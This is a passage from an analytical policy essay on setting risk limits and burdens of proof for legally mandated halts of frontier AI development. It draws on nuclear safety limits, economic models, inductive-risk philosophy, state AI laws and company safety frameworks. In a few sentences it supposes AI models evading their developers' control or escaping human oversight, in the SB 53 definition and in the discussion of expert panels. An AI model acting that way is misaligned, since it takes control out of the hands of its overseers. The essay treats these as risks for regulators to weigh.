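The regulator also needs a baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack is 2% without a company's new model and 2.3% with it. A 1% limit would halt the company if it applied to the total risk, but not if it applied only to the 0.3 percentage points the model adds. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to count the added risk, but they warn that this can miss risk that accumulates across companies. If five companies each add 0.3 points and each treats the others' models as part of the background, together they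 add 1.5 points and none of them has to stop.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes this planning stage as the one that determines which impacts get attention and how much risk is acceptable. It finds no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI, so the people drafting a halt rule can't look up most of these answers.

### Benefits, safeguards and doubt

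Once the scope is settled, Koessler and colleagues see three trade-offs in choosing the level of the risk limit: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and how to treat uncertainty.

Greater benefits justify a looser risk limit, but someone has to measure them. Maritime regulators adopted a ratio of benefits to deaths used in aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They measured benefits by company revenue, which would work badly for AI because revenue leaves out much of the value of a basic scientific discovery.

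Most regulators seem to have avoided the problem by copying limits from other industries or countries, so the result depends heavily on whom they copy. Koessler and colleagues report that, for accidents that kill 1,000 people, a yearly chance of 1 in a million is acceptable under British limits for transporting dangerous substances. Under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, even a chance a thousand times lower, 1 in a billion, is unacceptable. A legislator looking for an established limit to apply to AI could therefore find one to support almost any view.

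Under a single cap of 1% a month, a company at 0.9% has no duty to reduce the risk further, however little the safeguards would cost. Some regulators instead set two levels. Above the upper one, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, the company must keep reducing the risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the company at 0.9% could get down to 0.5% by spending $50 million. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the reduction would save 32 million lives on average, at less than $2 each. Under the two-level rule, the company would have to spend the money.

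Uncertainty forces a choice between two kinds of mistake. If assessors' best estimate is 0.6% but they can't rule out 3%, a rule that uses the best estimate lets the company continue, and one that uses the cautious end of the range halts it. A regulator can also build caution into the limit, as the Dutch nuclear authority does for large accidents. It limits the yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 × N people to 1 in 100,000 divided by N²:

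| Deaths | Highest yearly chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

Each tenfold rise in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter. If the regulator divided by N instead of N², the limit for 1,000 deaths would be 1 in 10 million a year. For eight billion deaths, the Dutch formula, which nobody wrote with extinction in mind, gives a limit of about 1 in 64 billion trillion a year. No AI company could ever show that it had met that limit.

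Koessler and colleagues think a risk estimate should not trigger a halt by itself, because estimates for AI are still too unreliable. They would use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company that crossed a risk limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

### One percent a month

The AI Futures Project's example of a risk limit allows each company a 1% chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe. A company at that limit would have about an 11.4% chance of causing one over a year, and about 45% over five years (1 − 0.99^60). If three companies were at the limit for five years and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them would cause a catastrophe would be about 84%. Companies might stay well below the limit, but a law that set it at 1% a month would permit these risks.

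Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses much smaller numbers. In the consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

The British figures describe one person's chance of dying, while the AI figure describes the chance of an event that would affect everyone. If that event killed everyone, each person's chance of dying in it would equal the chance that it happened. But existential risk also includes outcomes in which people survive and permanently lose power over their future. People may also accept more risk from AI than from a power station if they expect greater benefits from it.

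For a rough comparison, assume that an existential catastrophe would kill everybody. A monthly cap m that matches the "unacceptable" level then has to satisfy

1 − (1 − m)^12 = 1/10,000

which makes m about 1 in 120,000, or 0.0008%. The AI Futures Project's example is 1,200 times looser. To match the "broadly acceptable" level, the cap would have to be about 1 in 12 million a month. The assumption that everybody dies matters less than one might expect. If only a tenth of existential catastrophes killed everyone and the rest killed nobody, 1% a month would still be 120 times too high for the "unacceptable" level.

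ONR also has stricter figures, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year, for accidents that kill 100 people or more, which would include human extinction. By the higher figure, the monthly cap should be no more than about 1 in 1.2 million. The AI Futures Project's example is 12,000 times looser.

A monthly limit has the advantage that it can catch a short period of high risk that a yearly limit would miss. Suppose a company runs a risk of 0.2% in each of eleven months and 9% in the month when it first lets a new model run its research. Its total for the year is about 11%, which meets a yearly limit of 11.4%, but the 9% month far exceeds a monthly limit of 1%. ONR tells its inspectors not to accept a justification that relies solely on averaging a risk over a longer period.

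A limit per company also allows more total risk as more companies join the race. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which licensed nuclear sites before ONR did, held in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) that the risk of a major accident should be judged for all reactors together, since any of them could cause one. An AI law could likewise cap the industry's total risk at 1% a month and divide it among the companies, leaving each of five with about 0.2%. The government would then have to decide who gets a share, and a sixth company would have to persuade the others to give up some of theirs.

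### One company under four rules

The choice of metric can decide the outcome before anyone argues about the limit. In this example, an invented company called Calder would have to stop work on new models if it broke a rule. The capability limit is also invented, but the AI Futures Project has suggested the other limits as examples.

| Metric | Limit | Calder's figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
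| Compute share | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | 71% and 26% | Continues |
| Capability score | At most 160 on a combined index | 163 | Halts |
| Age of model | At least nine months for any model used in AI research | Seven months | Halts |
| Estimated risk | Below 1% existential risk a month | 0.9% | Continues |

Calder is the same company in every row, with the same models and the same staff.

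The compute rule suits Calder because it has plenty of customers. They gain too, since more chips are available to serve them. A research company with nothing to sell yet would have to find customers or leave most of its chips idle. The rule also favors large companies. If Calder owns two million chips, the 3% it has left for making models more capable is 60,000 chips, more than a start-up with 50,000 chips has. The rule gives some protection to people who fear a sudden jump in capability, but a company this large could still do a lot with its 3%.

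A limit on capability scores mostly hurts whichever company is ahead. Calder's rivals can keep working until they reach 160, and a foreign rival not subject to the law can exceed that score. People who wanted Calder's next model for medical research would have to wait. Those who worry about a race would probably welcome the rule. But a company whose model was brilliant at virology and mediocre at everything else might score under 160 and continue working.

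The age rule puts the greatest burden on companies that rely on their newest models to build the next ones. It would hardly affect a company that releases models slowly, and a company that trained a model early and kept it in reserve could start using it sooner than its rivals could use theirs. Calder's customers lose little at first because they can use the new model immediately. For the same reason, the rule does little for people who worry about what customers might do with the model.

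The main attraction of the risk rule is that it rewards companies with good security and careful researchers. But it also rewards companies that are good at persuading assessors, and a newcomer without a track record might struggle. The rule also gives assessors a lot of power. Suppose three of them put Calder's monthly risk at 0.3%, 0.5% and 1.9%. With equal weights, the average is 0.9% and Calder continues. If the regulator gives the most worried assessor double weight, the average rises to 1.15% and Calder has to stop.

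The other results would change almost as easily. A minimum of 75% for outside customers would halt Calder, while a capability limit of 165 or a wait of six months would let it continue. Dario Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would not affect a seven-month-old model. A law that used all four metrics would also need a rule for combining them. Calder would have to stop if breaking any one limit were enough to trigger a halt, but could continue if the law required three limits to be broken.

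### How much risk a richer world is worth

Economists can calculate an acceptable risk instead of borrowing one. Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how large a chance of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simple version of the model, AI raises consumption (what people can buy and use) by 10% a year, and each year of using AI carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up" and chose them to show how the trade-off works.

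The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000 and average consumption to be about $40,000, so the ratio, v, is roughly 6. If g is the growth from another year of AI and δ is the chance of extinction, it is worth continuing as long as

δ × v ≤ g

With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, people should continue until the ratio v reaches 10. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money benefits them less.

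How fast the ratio v rises depends on the curve that relates consumption to well-being, or utility. Economists describe the curve's bend with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. The ratio then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. This takes 40 years of AI growth and carries a total extinction risk of about 33%. Jones told Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, in *What point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise* that "the surprising thing here" is that people with these preferences would take such a gamble.

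When γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume. People should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. When γ is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years and a total risk of 2%. A technical assumption about how sharply a curve bends can therefore change the acceptable risk from one in three to one in fifty.

Raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% is enough to change the answer. At 2%, g divided by δ is only 5, which is below 6, so people should stop immediately whichever curve they have.

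A more detailed version of the model treats extinction as a one-time risk at the start and compares AI with ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking for different assumptions about what AI delivers.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

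In the two lower rows, where γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption barely raises the acceptable risk, but halving the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, raises it to more than a quarter. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are in the same units because both concern the chance of being alive. A regulator who used this model would therefore have to judge whether AI will cure cancer before choosing a risk limit.

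Giving future people more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on what AI is expected to deliver. When Jones does this with γ at 2, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives. I doubt many voters would accept a 91% chance of extinction on any terms, which is a reason to be suspicious of the model in that case.

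The simple model can also be used to test a cap of 1% a month, which is roughly a 12% risk a year. With v at 6, AI would have to raise consumption by about 72% a year to justify that risk. With growth of 10%, the highest starting risk justified under the model is about 1.7% a year, or 0.14% a month. These figures leave out any reduction in deaths, and they compare AI with a safe world in which nobody builds it, rather than one in which a rival does.

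Jones also finds that people with different incomes should want different limits. Poorer people gain more from each extra dollar, so they have more reason to accept risk, while rich people have more to lose. A global citizens' assembly would have many more poor members than the US Senate, so on this model it might choose a looser limit. That assumes the poor would get their share of the growth, which they may reasonably doubt.

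Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out important things. It doesn't include spending on safety, which might lower the risk, so it could be best to wait. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse and would want stricter limits than the model's.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American states have already put some figures of this kind into law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and neither stops AI development. But both define a catastrophe, and someone drafting a halt rule might well copy the definition.

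AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

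New York's original law covered death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures as California's law, more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. It adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as damage.

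An incident that killed 70 people would therefore have been too small for New York's original definition but would meet the amended one. The amendment also changed how the law weighs people against property. At first, 100 casualties counted the same as $1 billion in damage, or $10 million each, which is close to the value of a life that Jones uses. Now each casualty counts the same as about $20 million. I don't think the legislators intended to double this figure, since they were changing the law largely to match California's.

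The requirement that the harm come from a single incident probably matters more than whether the threshold is 50 or 100 people. If a model helped with thirty separate attacks that killed 40 people each, 1,200 people would die, but neither law would count the attacks as a catastrophe. Harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form also doesn't count.

Neither definition includes a probability. "Foreseeable and material" could mean 10% or 0.1%, so a halt rule would need to add a number. Even then, whether a halt happens could depend on how severe an incident must be to count. Suppose assessors estimate that a company has a 3% chance each year of causing an incident with more than 50 casualties and a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction. A yearly limit of 1% would halt the company if the law used California's definition of catastrophe, but not if it counted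 only extinction.

### A decisive number can still be a public one

Defenders of formulas can accept all of these calculations and reply that none of them is evidence that anybody hid anything. The effect of every rule depends on where its cutoff is. A voting age of 18, for example, openly excludes 17-year-olds.

The history of Britain's nuclear limits supports this reply. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE did so in 1988, invited comments and published all of them. It revised the document in 1992 after another inquiry examined it.

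HSE's reasoning is easy to follow. It found that large groups of workers, in jobs such as mining, ordinarily accepted a yearly risk of death of at most about 1 in 1,000. It decided that the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter, which gave 1 in 10,000. It noted that this was about the risk of dying in a traffic accident. Michael Barnes, who led the second inquiry, proposed 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for any large industrial plant, adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, and explained why. The choice of "ten times" was a value judgment, but HSE made it in a document written for the general public, which stated that such decisions "are not matters for experts alone".

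This is much better than what happened with the 3% deficit limit. Still, probably few British people could name the 1 in 10,000 figure, though it has lasted for more than thirty years. It might have lasted because people are content with it, or only because they have got used to it.

The British numbers also differ from the trigger in a formula-based halt because exceeding them doesn't automatically shut a plant down. ONR describes its risk framework as an aid to inspectors' judgment with no legal status. A plant above the "unacceptable" level can keep running if its operator shows that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further in the short term, though inspectors would look for a plan to reduce it later. Britain's example therefore shows that officials can discuss a risk limit openly, but not that people would accept one that shut plants down automatically.

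The American definitions are a more mixed case. Anyone can read the figures, and elected legislators voted for them. But Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the governor and legislative leaders negotiated New York's rewrite, and much of the argument was about whether the governor was weakening the law for AI companies. In California, a State Assembly committee analysis noted that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions after late amendments. California also requires a yearly review of which models and developers the law covers, but the review doesn't have to consider whether 50 people is still the right number. New York's new AI office can recommend updates to any part of the law in its annual reports from 2028.

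Without a published limit, it is much harder to see how much risk is being accepted. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a company that releases a model might be accepting an extra 0.01% chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon. If the company never states that figure, outsiders can't tell whether they would have agreed to it. If a cap of 1% a month is published, anyone can calculate that it allows a 45% risk over five years.

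Most people won't do the calculation, though, so Congress could require any bill with a risk limit to state it in several ways on the first page, such as 1% a month for each company, 11% a year, and 84% over five years for three companies. Members who voted for the bill could then hardly claim they didn't know how much risk 1% a month adds up to.

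## Whether measurement can be kept free of value judgments

Even after Congress has openly chosen a limit, somebody has to decide how sure experts must be that a company is above it before development stops, because experts can rarely be certain. This makes it harder to leave values to voters and facts to scientists, which is the appeal of having Congress set the limit and experts measure whether a company exceeds it.

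### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953) pointed out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. An inspector who certifies that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should be very confident, because a mistake could kill people, while one who certifies a batch of belt buckles can be less careful. Both might use the same statistics, but the reason for holding them to different standards is ethical.

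Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they thought that was sure enough, and whether they had ever put the question to themselves in those terms. A panel judging whether a new AI model could escape human control faces much the same questions.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this problem inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a factual claim. With an AI halt, experts can wrongly conclude that a company has crossed the limit, which causes a needless halt, or wrongly conclude that it has not, which prevents a needed one.

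### The cut-off for a halt

A little algebra shows how the costs of these mistakes determine how sure the experts need to be. Let p be the probability that a company has crossed the limit, L the cost of a missed halt, and B the cost of a needless one. Both costs are measured against making the right decision. If the regulator lets the company continue, the expected cost is p × L. If it halts the company, the expected cost is (1 − p) × B. Halting is therefore the better choice when

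p × L > (1 − p) × B

which rearranges to

p > B / (B + L)

This is a special case of a rule for choosing between any two actions, which Jeffrey (1956) sets out in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*.

Suppose a missed halt is 99 times as bad as a needless one. The cut-off is then 1%. If a missed halt is only nine times as bad, the cut-off is 10%. If the experts report a 5% chance that a company has crossed the limit, a regulator using the first ratio has to halt the company and one using the second has to let it continue, even though they agree on every fact about the model.

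Science cannot determine the ratio between L and B. Someone who thinks a foreign rival would soon build the same dangerous model will put L lower, because a halt would prevent less harm. A patient waiting for a new drug may put B higher. Choosing the ratio is also separate from choosing the capability limit. Congress could spend a year debating whether the limit should be 160 or 165 points without deciding what to do about a company with a 5% chance of being above it.

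A legislature also cannot avoid the choice by demanding certainty. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's concession that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". A rule that halted any company with a nonzero chance of being over the limit would therefore halt every company. A very large L has nearly the same effect. If a missed halt is a million times as bad as a needless one, the cut-off is about one in a million, and no panel could honestly report a probability that low for a frontier model. People who weigh extinction this heavily are in effect asking for a ban, and proposing one openly would be clearer.

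### Judgments inside the measurement

The details of a rule, such as its burden of proof, imply a ratio between the badness of a needless halt and that of a missed one, even if nobody writes the ratio down. One law might halt a company if assessors show that it has crossed the limit, and another might halt it unless they show that it has not. If "show" means being 95% sure, the first law halts a company when the probability that it has crossed the limit is above 95%, and the second when it is above 5%. By the formula, the first treats a needless halt as 19 times as bad as a missed one, and the second does the reverse. Switching from one wording to the other changes the relative weight of the two mistakes by a factor of 361, but it could look like a minor drafting edit.

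A safety margin involves the same choice. Suppose the limit is 160 points on a capability index, and the test has a typical error (standard deviation) of four points. If errors follow a bell curve and assessors know nothing else about the model, a measured score of 153 leaves about a 4% chance that the true score is above 160. The regulator would have to halt companies at about 151 to keep that chance below 1%, or at about 155 to keep it below 10%. A company whose model scores 153 would have to stop under the first margin but could continue under the second. An engineer can calculate the margin only after someone has decided how large a chance is acceptable.

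Testers also have to decide how thorough to be. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extended Rudner's argument from the final conclusion to the earlier stages of research, using studies of whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer in rats. These studies typically gave each dose to 50 to 100 rats. With only 50, researchers cannot detect a dose that causes cancer in an extra 1% of them, although an extra 1% would matter a great deal in a population of millions. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

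AI tests can also miss rare dangers. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of attempts, testers who try 50 times have a 61% chance of never seeing it (0.99^50). With 300 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) advises weighing what an evaluation would reveal against its burden, and judging the burden relative to the size and capacity of the company. This is sensible, since a test that bankrupts a start-up also does harm. But it means that a small company may get an easier test than a large one with an equally dangerous model, and somebody has to decide how many missed dangers to accept in exchange for the lighter burden.

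One of Douglas's examples concerns evidence that researchers had already collected. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a dioxin study that included a count of tumors on slides of rat liver. Other experts have since re-examined the same slides at least twice and reached different totals. In 1990, seven pathologists assembled by a contractor at the paper industry's request used a new classification system that was meant to be clearer. They still disagreed, so they voted and counted four out of seven as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after this review.

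Value judgments can affect a measurement even when everyone involved is honest. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, but calling them all malignant will produce false alarms. People who grade a chatbot's answers about viruses face the same problem when they can't tell whether an answer would help an attacker. Hiding which company made the model would help, but graders would still have to decide which kind of error to risk. The most capable models would also produce most of the borderline answers, so routinely calling those answers harmless would favor the models that the rule is supposed to catch.

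Douglas acknowledges that the argument has limits. Wanting something to be true is no reason to believe it, and when there is hardly any doubt, the consequences of a mistake hardly matter. A training run that used a third of the compute set by a threshold is below that threshold whatever anyone's values are. Inductive risk is therefore a large problem for risk thresholds but not for most compute thresholds.

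### Reporting only the probability

Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses, and let other people decide what to do. In his example, scientists have tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. If the scientists declare the batch safe or unsafe, they will serve either the doctor or the vet badly. If they report a probability, each can apply a suitable cut-off.

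This argument holds for AI too. A 5% chance that a model is above a capability limit may justify extra security, a higher insurance premium and a warning to hospitals, but not a halt. An official finding that the model is "below the threshold" would hide that 5% chance from everyone who needed to know about it.

Rudner had anticipated this move, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the weightiest difficulties for his view and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal. Douglas's example of the rats and slides seems more damaging than Rudner's argument, because the judgments she describes come before anyone has a probability to report. A legislature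 that receives a figure of 5% cannot tell whether it would have been 2% or 12% if the graders had made those judgments differently.

Betz (2013) gives a better answer in *In defence of the value free ideal*. Betz defends value-free advice on democratic grounds, because elected institutions, not "a handful of experts", should set society's goals. According to Bright, in *Du Bois' democratic defence of the value free ideal*, the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois supported the ideal for a related reason, since he thought the public would otherwise lose trust in science. Betz argues that critics wrongly assume scientists have to make plain claims, such as "dioxin is safe below this dose". Scientists can instead give a range, repeat the analysis under several assumptions, or say only that something is possible. If they hedge enough, their claims can be as certain as the fact that coal burns.

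His model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives to its authors. It describes six levels of understanding and how to report each in words or numbers, from a full probability distribution at the highest level to a statement that the process is poorly understood at the lowest.

Critics doubt that measurement can be kept free of value judgments. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that even the IPCC has to "translate" claims, and Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concludes that advisers must make value judgments for practical reasons. For example, if a panel has to rate a danger as low, medium or high, and the evidence falls between low and medium, it has to choose which way to round.

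Betz's defense works fairly well for advice to a legislature, whose members can read a range and argue about it, but less well for a formula-based halt. Suppose the cut-off is 1% and the panel reports, with great confidence, that the probability is between 0.1% and 10%. The panel has kept its values out of the report, but nobody can tell from it whether the company has to stop. Unless the legislature has said in advance which part of the range counts, the panel will have to choose which part to use.

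### "Meaningful uplift"

The limit discussed so far is a number, but AI companies have written most of their own capability thresholds in words. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks as of January 2026. Several depend on "uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker.

| Company | Part of the threshold | What somebody has to judge |
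|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | How well defended a target has to be |
| Google | "Sufficient uplift" for added harm "at severe scale" | How much help and how much harm |
| Amazon | "Material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker | How much help |
| Microsoft | "Meaningful uplift" for a low- to medium-skilled attacker | How much help |
| Magic | An expert's cost of finding new flaws falls at least tenfold | What the search would have cost without the model |

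Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of pulling off an attack from 1% to 2%. A company could correctly call this a one-percentage-point increase, and a critic could correctly call it a doubling. If 1,000 novices tried, there would be about ten more successful attacks. Whether that increase is "meaningful" depends on how bad the attacks are and what else the model is good for, so a company that decides this is setting a limit on acceptable risk, even though it appears to be only measuring.

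Anthropic has declined to set a threshold in advance for some capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its policy, in which the company promised "ongoing assessments" until it could determine what the threshold and safeguards should be. This is at least candid, and it may be wise when nobody understands a danger well, but outsiders cannot check a company against a threshold it has not yet written.

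The obvious way to fix vague thresholds is to use numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds that phrases like "meaningful uplift" point to a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. Researchers have begun to replace such phrases with numbers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing misuse thresholds on expected harm and setting a minimum threshold for cyber risk. For biology, it still lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, which are a key input.

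Calculating the numbers also requires judgments, however. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a model gives a novice a 50% chance at each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 6% of the time (0.5^4). If one underlying skill determines all four, so the novice completes either every step or none, it succeeds 50% of the time. Most current risk models assume independence, but according to the workshop paper this is rarely justified, because a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Under a 10% limit, this assumption alone could determine whether the company has to stop.

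Risk models also cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so workshop participants thought that many of them give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is enough to decide which safeguard to build first. To enforce a limit, however, a regulator may need an upper bound, and nobody can check one against past AI catastrophes because there have been none. A regulator who treats the lower bound as the best estimate has made an unstated choice to tolerate more missed halts.

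### How Anthropic has decided

Anthropic made such a judgment in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, as making its models harder to steal or misuse for catastrophic harm. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). In such cases, he said, "we want to bias towards caution". Anthropic added that it might remove the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold for requiring them.

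Anthropic put the burden of proof on safety. But extra protections are a much smaller sacrifice than a halt. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post from the same month, describes the company's more demanding promise not to release a model it found too risky until it had sufficient safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organizers of a statement criticizing the company cited that decision in November, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

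Under the formula, a company could add protections to a model but decide not to pause it, without changing its estimate of the danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that failing to act on a dangerous model would cost $10 billion, needless protections would cost $10 million, and a needless pause would cost $2 billion. The cut-off is then about a 0.1% chance of danger for adding protections and about 17% for pausing, so a 5% chance would justify the protections but not the pause.

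A company's cut-off for pausing may not be right for everyone else. Much of the cost of pausing alone is revenue that goes to competitors, and the public loses little when customers switch to another good model. But a lone pause also prevents less harm if those competitors carry on. A law that bound all of them would change both the cost and the harm prevented, so a company's refusal to pause alone is weak evidence about what a common rule should require.

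In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was still below the company's higher biology threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which concerns existing ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the judgment on Mythos but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

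This doubt affects how much weight a reassuring test result deserves. Suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. If the tests catch 90% of such models and never give a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they catch only half, the chance is still about 5%, which is enough to halt the company if a missed halt is 99 times as bad as a needless one. The company could truthfully announce in both cases that its tests found no crossing.

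Anthropic does not always base its actions on whether it finds that a model has crossed a threshold. According to gentic.news, it concluded that the earlier Claude Mythos 5 was below the higher biology threshold but still used the protections meant for both thresholds. Jeffrey would probably approve, because the company chose its action separately from its finding. A formula-based halt ties the two together, which would give a company a strong reason to keep finding that the threshold had not been crossed.

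Anthropic has also adjusted its safeguards in the other direction. Its Fable 5 model switches to a less capable one when a filter flags a question about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these switches by about 85% in its tests, so that people asking about their lab results would be interrupted far less often. A better filter can reduce false alarms without missing more attackers, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms and missed attackers to accept, and at present Anthropic makes that decision.

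### Putting the judgments into the rule

Along with the limit, a legislature could publish how much worse it considers a missed halt than a needless one. If Congress declared a missed halt 99 times as bad, assessors would know to recommend a halt whenever the probability that one was needed exceeded 1%, and voters could object to the ratio. Politicians would probably hate to state it, because they would be admitting how much danger they will accept to avoid a needless halt. One ratio would also fit some cases badly, since failing to halt a model that helps people commit fraud is not as bad as failing to halt one that helps them start a pandemic.

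A published ratio would not settle the smaller judgments either. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that no formal method can resolve all the trade-offs in scientific inquiry. Caution could also be counted several times. If graders, modelers and the final panel each double their figures to be safe, the result is eight times too high. The rule could require everyone except the final panel to aim for accuracy, but graders would still have to lean one way or the other on borderline answers.

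Another remedy is to set the burden of proof in the law, along with the safety margin and a minimum number of tests. Congress might require a halt unless assessors are 95% sure that a company is below the limit. Companies would know the standard in advance, and officials couldn't relax it for a favorite. But for some dangers the evidence is so thin that nobody could honestly be 95% sure either way. The law would then halt every company, or none if it instead required assessors to be 95% sure that a company was above the limit. Assessors might also claim to be 95% sure to avoid shutting down an industry.

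Experts could instead report probabilities to a political body, as Jeffrey's argument suggests, and let it decide on each halt. This keeps the final value judgment in public view but loses the main advantage of a formula, because politicians would have to decide under the pressure that the rule was supposed to protect them from. The experts would face pressure too. Participants in the workshop on risk modeling liked the idea of an IPCC for AI, but noted that governments that want low estimates have been able to pressure the IPCC. AI companies and their governments would also want low estimates.

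As a compromise, the legislature could set the cut-off in advance and the panel could report a range, with the assumptions that produce each end. If the cut-off is 1% and the range runs from 2% to 8%, the company halts whichever assumptions the graders favor. If the cut-off is 10%, it continues. If the cut-off is 5%, the outcome depends on the assumptions, and the panel could send the case to the political body with a default in force, such as a 30-day halt. Politicians would then not have to decide the clear cases. But estimates of the most serious dangers from AI are so uncertain that most of the ranges that matter would probably include the cut-off.

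## How earlier automatic rules affected public debate and accountability

No government has yet halted AI development by formula, so nobody knows how officials and voters would behave afterwards. But there are records of other automatic rules, including the World Bank's pandemic bonds, Switzerland's limit on federal spending, Germany's "emergency brake" on COVID-19 infections, and a Swedish rule that cuts pensions when the system runs short of money. The questions worth asking about each are who chose the number, whether people debated it openly, who could challenge the rule once it took effect, and whether anyone changed it.

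Four well-documented rules are better evidence than guesswork, but they are not a representative sample of automatic rules, and none of them stopped companies from developing a technology.

### Pandemic bonds

After Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money quickly to poor countries during an outbreak. Some of the money came from investors who bought pandemic bonds. According to the World Bank (2017), they would lose part or all of their investment if an outbreak met set conditions on the number of deaths, the speed of spread and whether the disease had crossed a border. Publicly available World Health Organization data would determine whether the conditions were met.

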